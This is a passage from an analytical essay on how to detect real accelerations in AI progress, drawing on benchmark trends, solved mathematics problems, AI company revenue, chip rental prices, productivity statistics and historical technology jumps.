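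Curves with ever-shorter doubling times don't clearly fit the data better either. METR's doubling time was 89 days for the models of 2024 and 2025 on the January suite, and about 110 days on the latest suite. Because the suites differ, this can't show a slowdown, but it doesn't support a further acceleration. There is evidence of acceleration at one company, Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

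### Counting solved mathematics problems

Counts of solved problems don't depend on a benchmark's scoring or scale. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, compared with an earlier record of four in a year. AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the last few months of that period, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

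Ruling out chance doesn't require a formal test. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about 0.7 problems on a list of 100 would be resolved each year.

A monitor could have flagged the increase early, because with an expected 0.35 solutions per half-year, even three in six months would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that solutions arrive independently, which is not quite true because one proof can settle several related problems.

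The count establishes a break in the output of mathematics, but it can't show that AI capability improved faster, because steady progress can produce the same pattern. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A system that solves every problem below its own level will have solved 2 when it reaches 3, 16 at 4 and 50 at 5. The number of new solutions each year rises from 2 to 14 to 34, even though capability grows at a constant rate.

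A jump in results can also reflect greater effort. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. An effort on that scale creates a spike on the day of publication, even if the model could have solved some of the problems months before. To measure capability, a researcher would give successive models the same problems and the same budget.

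That would also supply the number of failures, which counts of successes leave out. OpenAI's success rate was about 9%, compared with the 45% it had announced for an earlier set of problems. For another OpenAI result, a commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the company had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. The commenter said the benchmark with the clearest denominator was FrontierMath's collection of open problems. AI had solved 3 of its 50 problems at the time.

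The choice of list affects the count too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, which language models judge in pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's release included results on 90 of those 500. Some of the release's results are partial. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. ProofAtlas' October edition listed 243 problems as open with some cases solved, so a looser definition of "resolved" could make a count much higher.

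A list compiled afterwards may also favour problems that became famous because someone solved them. ProofAtlas limits this bias by fixing the ranks in each edition and keeping solved problems at their original rank.

Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 new results, or 21%, are counterexamples, so AI's skill seems fairly broad within mathematics rather than limited mainly to searching for counterexamples. But computers can check the answers in mathematics, so the count can't show whether progress has also sped up in work that depends on judgement.

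## Usage, revenue and computing prices

Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because developers can't persuade thousands of companies to keep paying for something useless as easily as they can train a model towards a benchmark. Revenue also covers work that no computer can check, which most benchmarks leave out, and it should respond to better models sooner than national output per hour does.

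Revenue is price times quantity, and either can change while capability stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which by OpenAI's own figures matched the older GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task. A customer who switched and did the same work would spend about 80% less. Advertising can raise revenue without any improvement in the models. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising business was bringing in $1 billion a year less than 200 days after its launch. A developer that is short of chips has to limit its customers' use, so its revenue can jump when a new data centre opens.

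### Revenue up to late 2026

Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Later figures show that growth then slowed. Most are run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the end of 2025 and $105 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

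The total was therefore about $131 billion at the end of October, 4.4 times its level ten months before. That is equivalent to 5.9-fold growth a year, still faster than in 2025. But annualised growth slowed from about 8.6-fold over the seven months to the end of July to about 2.4-fold over the next three months. The OpenAI estimate is the less reliable part of the total. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the same flat figure as Forlini, but both rely on one Wall Street Journal report with anonymous sources.

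Run rates are also noisy. Anthropic multiplies the usage fees of the past 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Its run rate grew by about 4.5% a month in August and September, then by 14% in October. Someone who compared only those periods would conclude that growth had suddenly tripled. Until it filed to go public, Anthropic also chose when to publish the number, and a company that publishes only after good months will appear to grow in jumps. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic repeatedly published its run rate in funding and partnership announcements, including figures of $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May.

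Outsiders also can't be sure that two companies' run rates measure the same thing. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces at their full price and records the marketplace's fee as an expense. If the fee were 20%, a company that switched from counting only what it keeps to counting the full price would report 25% more revenue from the same sales.

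Quarterly revenue under standard accounting rules is a better series, though a short one. These are Anthropic's figures, taken or worked out from those in Sacra's *Anthropic*, Fortune (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter:

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.20 | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 91% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% |
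| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but it had fallen to almost the same rate at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the series. Price cuts explain little of the latest fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million. Adding that back raises the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%, and this overstates the effect of the cuts because customers would have bought less at the old prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that Anthropic's models had become less attractive than its rivals', that customers disliked how it retained data from Claude Fable, and that usage may be lower in summer. If customers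 moved to a rival, Anthropic's growth would slow without any slowdown in AI overall.

### Faster total growth without faster companies

Todd noticed that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows 10-fold:

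| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold |

This is a composition effect. The total's growth is the average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. In the first year, that is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.15. The faster-growing company starts the third year with almost half the revenue. On a logarithmic chart, each company follows a straight line but the total always curves upwards, so with enough data the tests for a structural break would show an acceleration.

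To separate this effect from a real acceleration, we can assume each company grows at a steady rate and compare the actual total with the projected one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion and Anthropic's $9 billion. The table projects these forward at 3.5-fold and 10-fold annual growth, respectively. The actual July figures come from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), although OpenAI's figure is from August.

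| Run rate ($ billion) | July 2026, steady growth | July 2026, actual | October 2026, steady growth | October 2026, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 44 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Anthropic | 34 | 65 | 61 | 81 |
| Total | 78 | 105 | 121 | 131 |

In July the total was 34% higher than steady growth would have produced, so the composition effect can't explain the whole surge. Anthropic's own growth had sped up, putting it more than three months ahead of its trend. By October it was only about six weeks ahead, and the total was only 8% above the steady-growth level. The surge looks more like a temporary burst than a lasting change in slope.

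Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing 10-fold a year once it had overtaken OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate. Since the summer, both companies' run rates have grown at a little over twofold a year. So far that favours a slowdown to OpenAI's rate, though Anthropic's 14% rise in October would amount to nearly fivefold growth a year if it continued.

The same effect can occur inside one company. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports growth of nearly 50% on the previous quarter. OpenAI's business revenue had doubled and its consumer revenue had risen by 20%, which left the two about equal. If both had kept growing at those rates, total growth would have risen to 60% in the next quarter without either part speeding up, but the run rate stalled instead.

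### The start of an S-curve

New products often follow an S-shaped adoption curve. Growth is roughly exponential at first, then slows as fewer potential customers remain. The usual equation is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. While y is far below K, the equation is almost the same as y = Ke^(−rt₀) × e^(rt), which is plain exponential growth. Early data can reveal r and the product Ke^(−rt₀), but not K itself. If revenue triples every year, a market ten times as large that reaches its midpoint 2.1 years later looks the same at first:

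| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 4 | 45 | 75 | 81 |
| 5 | 71 | 196 | 243 |

After two years, revenue in the smallest market is only 7% below what it would be with unlimited growth, a gap smaller than the monthly noise in a run rate. The gap is obvious by the fourth year, when revenue has already reached nearly half of the market's maximum.

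A slowdown doesn't show where revenue will level off either. An S-curve fitted to Anthropic's revenue for the last three quarters of 2025 would have given a ceiling of about $3.2 billion a quarter, which revenue passed in the next quarter. An S-curve fitted to the first three quarters of 2026 gives a ceiling of about $78 billion a year, and the run rate was above that by the end of October.

You and Bye describe how a technology's growth may consist of several stacked S-curves, each starting when the product becomes good enough for a new use. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualised revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started another curve when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. Growth speeds up sharply at the start of each curve,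 even if capability has been improving steadily and has merely crossed a threshold that customers care about.

You and Bye also distinguish between growth due to better models and growth due to diffusion, in which more people adopt existing ones. Diffusion can take a long time, as it did with electricity, and revenue would probably keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. Cape Fear Advisors report that models less than about six months old accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. This does not necessarily show that better models matter more than diffusion, because customers tend to switch to the newest model even for work that the old one could do.

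Forecasts that depend on the shape of the curve therefore vary widely. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued, and at least $193 billion at any of the growth rates they measured from the company's filing. They concluded that six quarters of data were too few to choose between these forecasts. The low figure looks pessimistic because the run rate in October was already $81 billion, so revenue would hardly have to grow to reach it.

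### Tokens, users and business surveys

A token is a word or part of one, so token counts measure how much text models process. They respond faster than revenue, and price cuts affect them only by increasing use. But some tokens are worth much more than others. Sacra lists output prices of $10 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. In one August week, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that token volume is not the same as requests, users or spending.

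A change in how models work could cause a false break in token counts. If a model starts writing five tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of its answer, the count rises sixfold while customers get the same number of answers. Agents have a similar effect because they call a model many times to complete one task. An analyst can check for this by counting completed tasks or by comparing tokens with spending at constant prices.

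User counts are easier to understand, but they measure how many people have adopted AI rather than how much they use it. By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million paid. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly totals. A company would create a jump in its user count if it switched from weekly to monthly figures or built a chatbot into software people already use.

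User counts can also miss a real break. About 11,900 customers accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, and a user count would not show that growth.

Official business surveys avoid some of these problems because they regularly sample a broad range of firms, but their results can change when the question does. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about AI use in any business function, including tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping. The reported share rose from about one firm in ten to more than one in six. A chart that joins the two series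 shows a sudden surge in adoption, but much of the rise came from the new wording.

A false break caused by a change in question wording appears on the exact date of the change, usually as a jump in level. A statistical agency can measure it by asking half the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months. Even when the wording stays the same, a yes-or-no survey counts a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as a firm that has automated a whole department.

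### Chip rental prices

The price of renting AI chips reflects what people will pay for another hour of computing, and Todd reasons that it should move towards the value of the work an AI can do in that hour. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and Todd estimates that it could run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If AI could fully replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, and chips remained scarce, rents could rise sharply.

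The price of renting computing power had been falling by about 30% a year as newer chips became more efficient. Then, in the four months before Todd wrote, it rose by 30%. It would have fallen by 11% on the old trend, so it ended up 46% above that trend, a gap equal to about 13 months of the usual decline. This is a large departure from a steady trend, but Todd could not tell whether it was a brief effect of new coding agents or the start of a lasting rise.

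Evidence from later in the year suggests that computing remained scarce. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter. The company said in its filing that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Short-term rentals often cost more in any market, so the premium is weaker evidence than a continuous series of prices would be.

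The price of renting chips can rise because AI has become more capable or because chips are in short supply. The quantity rented helps to distinguish these causes, since higher demand raises both price and quantity, while lower supply raises the price but reduces the quantity. However, demand may also rise because developers are using investors' money to train new models, before any customer has found those models useful.

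An average price can also rise because the mix of chips changes. Suppose an older chip rents for $2 an hour and a newer one for $4, and the newer one makes up 10% of rentals. The average is $2.20. If both prices then fall by 10% while the newer chip's share grows to 50%, the average rises by 23% to $2.70. An analyst should therefore follow the price of one chip on the same contract terms, or the price per unit of computing.

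## Productivity statistics

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, but not how much more they produce with it. Economists usually look for that gain in labour productivity, or output per hour, which is an index of inflation-adjusted output divided by an index of hours worked. The US government publishes the figure every quarter for nonfarm businesses, which account for about three-quarters of national output. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out, no survey measures productivity directly, so errors in the output or hours data affect the ratio.

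The Bureau reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which magnifies the noise. In the second quarter of 2020, output per hour rose 4.1%, which was published as an annual rate of 17.3%. It rose because businesses were shutting down in the pandemic and hours fell even faster than output. An analyst looking for breaks would have found a large one unrelated to technology.

Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together. In its simplest form,

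TFP growth = growth in output per hour − (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If output per hour grows by 2.5%, capital per hour grows by 3% and capital earns 40% of income, TFP grows by 1.3%. The other 1.2 points come from capital deepening, which means each worker has more equipment and software. A boom in data centres can therefore raise output per hour without raising TFP.

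### Why a jump in capability arrives late and diluted

Suppose a new model saves a fifth of the time on a tenth of all working hours. That frees 2% of hours, so output per hour ends up about 2% higher. If firms take four years to adopt the model, the sudden jump in capability appears in productivity statistics as only half a percentage point of extra annual growth for four years, after which growth returns to its old rate.

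Larger gains usually require firms to reorganise, as factories did for electric motors. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) gives the example of lenders that save time and money by using AI to review loan documents but keep the same lending process. Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares this to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged.

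Productivity statistics miss some gains from AI. If AI helps a bank give better advice at the same price, statisticians may record no extra output. The nonfarm business figures also exclude gains inside government agencies.

### How many quarters a test needs

Take an analyst who knows the old trend and compares it with average growth since a suspected break. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of σ points, the average of n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. To limit false positives to 5%, the analyst reports a rise only when the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the old trend. To catch a real rise of δ points 80% of the time, δ has to equal another 0.842 standard errors on top of that, or 2.487 in total. Solving for n gives

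n = 6.18 × (σ/δ)²

With a standard deviation of 3 points and a rise of 1 point, the test needs 56 quarters, or 14 years. The official data give a similar answer. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, report a standard deviation of 2.90 points for 2000 to 2015, using the figures as they stood five years after each quarter. That cuts the wait to 52 quarters, or 13 years. Other periods give very different results:

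| Quarterly growth figures | Standard deviation (points) | Quarters needed for a 1-point rise | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015, after five years of revisions | 2.90 | 52 | 13 |
| 2000–2015, as first published | 2.42 | 37 | 9 |
| Mid-2013 to 2019 | 2.0 | 25 | 6 |
| Mid-2013 to mid-2023, including the pandemic | 3.6 | about 80 | 20 |

The first published figures vary less partly because they rely on projections, so they may also be slow to reflect a new trend.

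The formula understates the wait because it assumes the old trend is known exactly. Estimating both trends from equally long periods takes 104 quarters on each side of the break, or 52 years of data in total. But the formula also overstates the wait, because strong quarters are often followed by weak ones, which cancels some of the noise. From 2013 to 2019, growth over four quarters had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 if the quarters had been independent. That could shorten the wait by almost half.

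The size of the change matters most. The test needs 13 quarters to detect a rise of 2 points. The half-point rise in the earlier example would take 208 quarters to detect but would end after 16, so the test would probably miss it. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, cites widely different forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, projects economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.5% in total over a decade. If hours worked stayed about the same, the test would detect growth at Amodei's rate within a quarter or two. It would need more than 5,000 years to detect Acemoglu's extra 0.05 points a year.

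### How economists found the breaks of the 1970s and 1990s

US output per hour grew by 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972 and by 1.5% from 1973 to 1996. It then grew by 2.9% a year for about ten years and by 1.6% for the next fifteen, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). By the formula above, a change of 1.4 points takes about 27 quarters to detect, or nearly seven years. Economists have tried to shorten that delay with better tests, more kinds of data and evidence from individual firms.

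The tests for a break at an unknown date, described earlier, came into wide use in the 1990s. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied them to output per hour in US durable-goods manufacturing and found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996. However, the result covered only one part of the economy, placed the break within a four-year range, and was published five to nine years after the event.

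Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, added data on consumption and pay to the productivity data. In growth theory, a lasting rise in productivity growth eventually raises both at about the same rate, whereas a brief fluctuation in output need not. If all three speed up together, a lasting change is more likely. Kahn and Rich assumed that the economy switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state, and estimated the probability of each. An early conference version reports that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a switch. With the other series included, the version published in 2007 dates the return to high growth to 1997, nearly 25 years after the slowdown.

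To find out how soon the model would have detected each change in growth, the Cleveland Fed's study reran it on the data available in August of each year. The probability of high growth had clearly risen by 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. For the slowdown that began in 2005, the probability had clearly fallen by 2006 and nearly matched the later estimate by 2007. The delay was one to two years in both cases.

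This result makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because Kahn and Rich already knew about the first two breaks when they developed it. The 2005 slowdown is a fairer test. In late 2006, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* still described the underlying trend as strong despite recent weak data. The model has also given false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

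Professional forecasters seem to have adjusted gradually. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that a simple rule describes their forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s well. After each new figure, forecasters move their estimate of the trend part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (latest growth − old estimate)

With a small g, forecasters react less to noise but are slow to notice a real change. For example, if g were 10% a year, they would have accepted about half of a change after six and a half years and 90% of it after 22. The Cleveland Fed notes a common view that policymakers in the 1970s were slow to recognise the slowdown. They overestimated how fast the economy could grow without causing inflation, which may have pushed prices up.

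In September 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that productivity was already improving and helping to contain inflation. Businesses were investing heavily in computers, but the official figures for 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration. As Daly recounts, Greenspan distrusted those figures and studied data on individual industries and reports from executives. Retailers were cutting their stocks with inventory software, trucking companies were using GPS to avoid empty journeys, and manufacturers were reducing waste with computer-aided design.

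Later revisions showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995. Greenspan therefore probably recognized the change about two years after it began, but two to three years before Kahn and Rich's model would have detected it with near certainty. This is one success, and people remember it because Greenspan was right. Executives may describe their new software enthusiastically whether or not a boom follows.

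The better figures also did not settle what had caused the acceleration. Seven years after the rebound, economists were still arguing about how widely it had spread. Nordhaus (2002) describes Robert Gordon's argument that, after adjusting for the business cycle and changes in measurement, productivity had not rebounded at all outside the computer industry.

### Data revisions

The Bureau publishes its first estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter and keeps revising it as tax records and fuller surveys arrive. Glaser and colleagues found that the figures stabilize after about five years. By then the estimate for a single quarter had moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, mostly because of revisions to output rather than hours. Revisions also lowered the estimate of average growth for 2000 to 2015 from 2.18% to 1.86%. That 0.32-point reduction is about a third of the 1-point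 change in trend that the analyst in the earlier example was looking for.

Some later revisions change the definition of output. In 2013, for example, the government began to count research and development as investment, which raised the recorded level of output in every period. An analyst who compares old growth rates, as first published, with new ones can therefore mistake a change in accounting for a change in the economy.

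Better data would solve only part of the problem. Orphanides and van Norden (2002) studied the output gap, the difference between actual output and its estimated trend, in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*. They found that later corrections to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the error came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, not from data revisions.

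A small data revision can also change a model's results. Until August 2024, Kahn and Rich's model indicated that the US was in a low-growth period. In September the government revised the national accounts, raising estimated productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and estimated growth in consumption and pay by more. With the revised figures and one more quarter of data, the model's estimated probability of high growth was 41%.

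The Bureau first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8% and then cut it to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported in June. By August the estimate was back at 0.8%, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%. If revisions follow the pattern that Glaser and colleagues found, the 90% interval for the figure after revisions runs from about −0.3% to 6.9%.

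On 8 December the Bureau raised that estimate to 4.9%, which its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) describes as the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. But in August the official series had shown 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau must have since lowered that figure, so 4.9% is the highest rate since 2020 partly because of that revision.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology may also take years to show up in productivity statistics because firms first have to invest in using it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argued that much of this investment is intangible, such as the time staff spend redesigning processes, learning new tools and organising data. The statistics count these hours as input but leave out much of what they produce. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first, then rises quickly once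 the investment starts to raise output.

For example, suppose a firm has 100 hours of labour and produces one unit an hour. It spends 10 of those hours on redesign in each of the first two years. Each year's redesign raises output per production hour by 0.05 units from the following year onwards. If an hour of redesign is worth one unit, the figures are:

| Year | Units produced | Measured growth in output per hour | True output, including redesign | True growth |
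|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 90 | −10% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 94.5 | 5% | 104.5 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 110 | 16% | 110 | 5% |

Measured productivity falls and then rises in a J-shaped curve. The statistics omit the investment in the first year and overstate the gain in the third, when most of the measured growth comes from staff returning to production. A surge in measured productivity can therefore lag the real improvement and overstate its size.

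The theory fits the history of computers fairly well, since faster growth came more than 20 years after they began to spread. But it is hard to test with national data alone, because a supporter can read weak growth as investment and strong growth as the return on it, and the theory doesn't specify how long the first phase should last. Separate estimates of intangible investment would make a better test. If the theory is right, the firms that invest most should show the largest dip in productivity, followed by the largest rise.

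The Cleveland Fed's study adds that mismeasurement need not hide a break. If the statistics always understate growth by half a point, a rise from 1.5% to 2.9% appears as a rise from 1.0% to 2.4% on the same date. The error hides a break only if it grows at about the same time as productivity speeds up. That may have happened since 2005, as firms invested more in software and other intangibles, in which case Kahn and Rich's model could have missed a return to faster growth.

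### Whether AI shows in the figures for 2025 and 2026

These are the Bureau's figures for nonfarm businesses as of December 2026:

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019, per year | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019, per year | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947, per year | 2.2% |

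Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) led with the strongest quarterly productivity growth in six years. Growth had been similarly strong in a quarter a year earlier, at 4.9%. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked that earlier growth to heavy business investment in AI. But growth slowed to 1.6%, 0.8% and 1.4% in the next three quarters, according to figures published in August.

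The comparison between business cycles is more useful because it covers 27 quarters. Growth has been 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous cycle. If the trend had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in eight, assuming independent quarters and a standard deviation of 2.90 points. The faster period also began three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of it.

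According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson argued in a February article for the Financial Times that the US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", when the payoff begins. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. Official estimates published the next month were lower. CME Group's US data page gives growth of 2.2% for 2025, a slowdown from 3.0% in 2024.

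The longer trend gives better support to Brynjolfsson's view. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) estimated trend growth at 2.5% in early 2026, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. It also reported early benefits at the few large firms outside the technology sector that were furthest ahead in adopting AI. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm output rose by 2.6% while hours rose by only 0.2%, so nearly all the growth came from producing more per hour.

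Sceptics point to how narrow the gains are. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small group of industries accounted for most of the acceleration since late 2022. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but this explained little of the change in overall productivity growth. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also doubted that AI was visible in economic data (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

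Other causes could explain some of the acceleration. The Cleveland Fed lists the end of pandemic supply problems, remote work and a rise in new businesses. In 2025 it considered firms' adoption of generative AI too low to have played a significant role. Daly, speaking two days after Ma's article appeared, cited a survey of more than 5,000 executives that found AI had little effect on productivity over the previous three years. She suggested that firms might still be learning to use new tools, which would put them near the start of the J-curve rather than in its harvest phase.

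The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a model with high-growth and low-growth states, much like Kahn and Rich's. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of high growth was 57% based on output per hour but 21% based on total factor productivity. This gap is hard to interpret, but the most likely reason for it is capital deepening, as companies spend heavily on data centres and software. If so, AI is already affecting productivity, but mainly through firms' spending on it, which doesn't show that the models have made the rest of the economy more efficient.

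The same gap opened in about mid-1996, when output per hour began to pull ahead of TFP, and both later showed a boom. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model on only the data up to 1997, the results were also uncertain, and output per hour again gave the more optimistic reading. This resemblance is a reason not to dismiss the recent figures, but one earlier boom is not enough to establish how often such a gap appears without a boom following.

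Real hourly pay rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, far less than productivity. In Kahn and Rich's approach, weak pay growth is evidence against a lasting change in the productivity trend. This assumes that workers' share of output stays fairly stable, but that share has fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If AI is helping companies to produce more without paying workers more, the pay data that helped to identify the boom of the 1990s could now make a new one harder to detect.

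## How past technologies jumped and spread, and who noticed

The productivity boom of the 1990s is one of several precedents for AI. Some earlier inventions brought more than a century's worth of progress in a single day, while the steam engine and the electric motor took decades to noticeably raise national output. Experts at the time missed some real discontinuities and briefly believed in at least one that never happened.

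### A catalogue of jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, examines 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, though Grace's announcement also gives the count as 37. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

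The researchers kept the old rate of progress after one surprising record and switched to a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

They found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, 39 of which were worth at least a century. Only 14 of those 39 were also robust, or clear departures from an established trend. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can break several records:

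| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 230 |
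| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The Eiffel Tower shows why a huge jump may not be robust. In 1889 it was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend in all-time height records, but that record had hardly moved since the pyramids, so there was little trend to depart from. The record among freestanding structures that still existed at the time had recently been rising, and the tower was only 54 years ahead of that trend. The researchers judged this smaller jump robust. They made these judgements by eye, and Grace would not be surprised if corrections changed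 one or two of the ten events.

### Two of the jumps worked through

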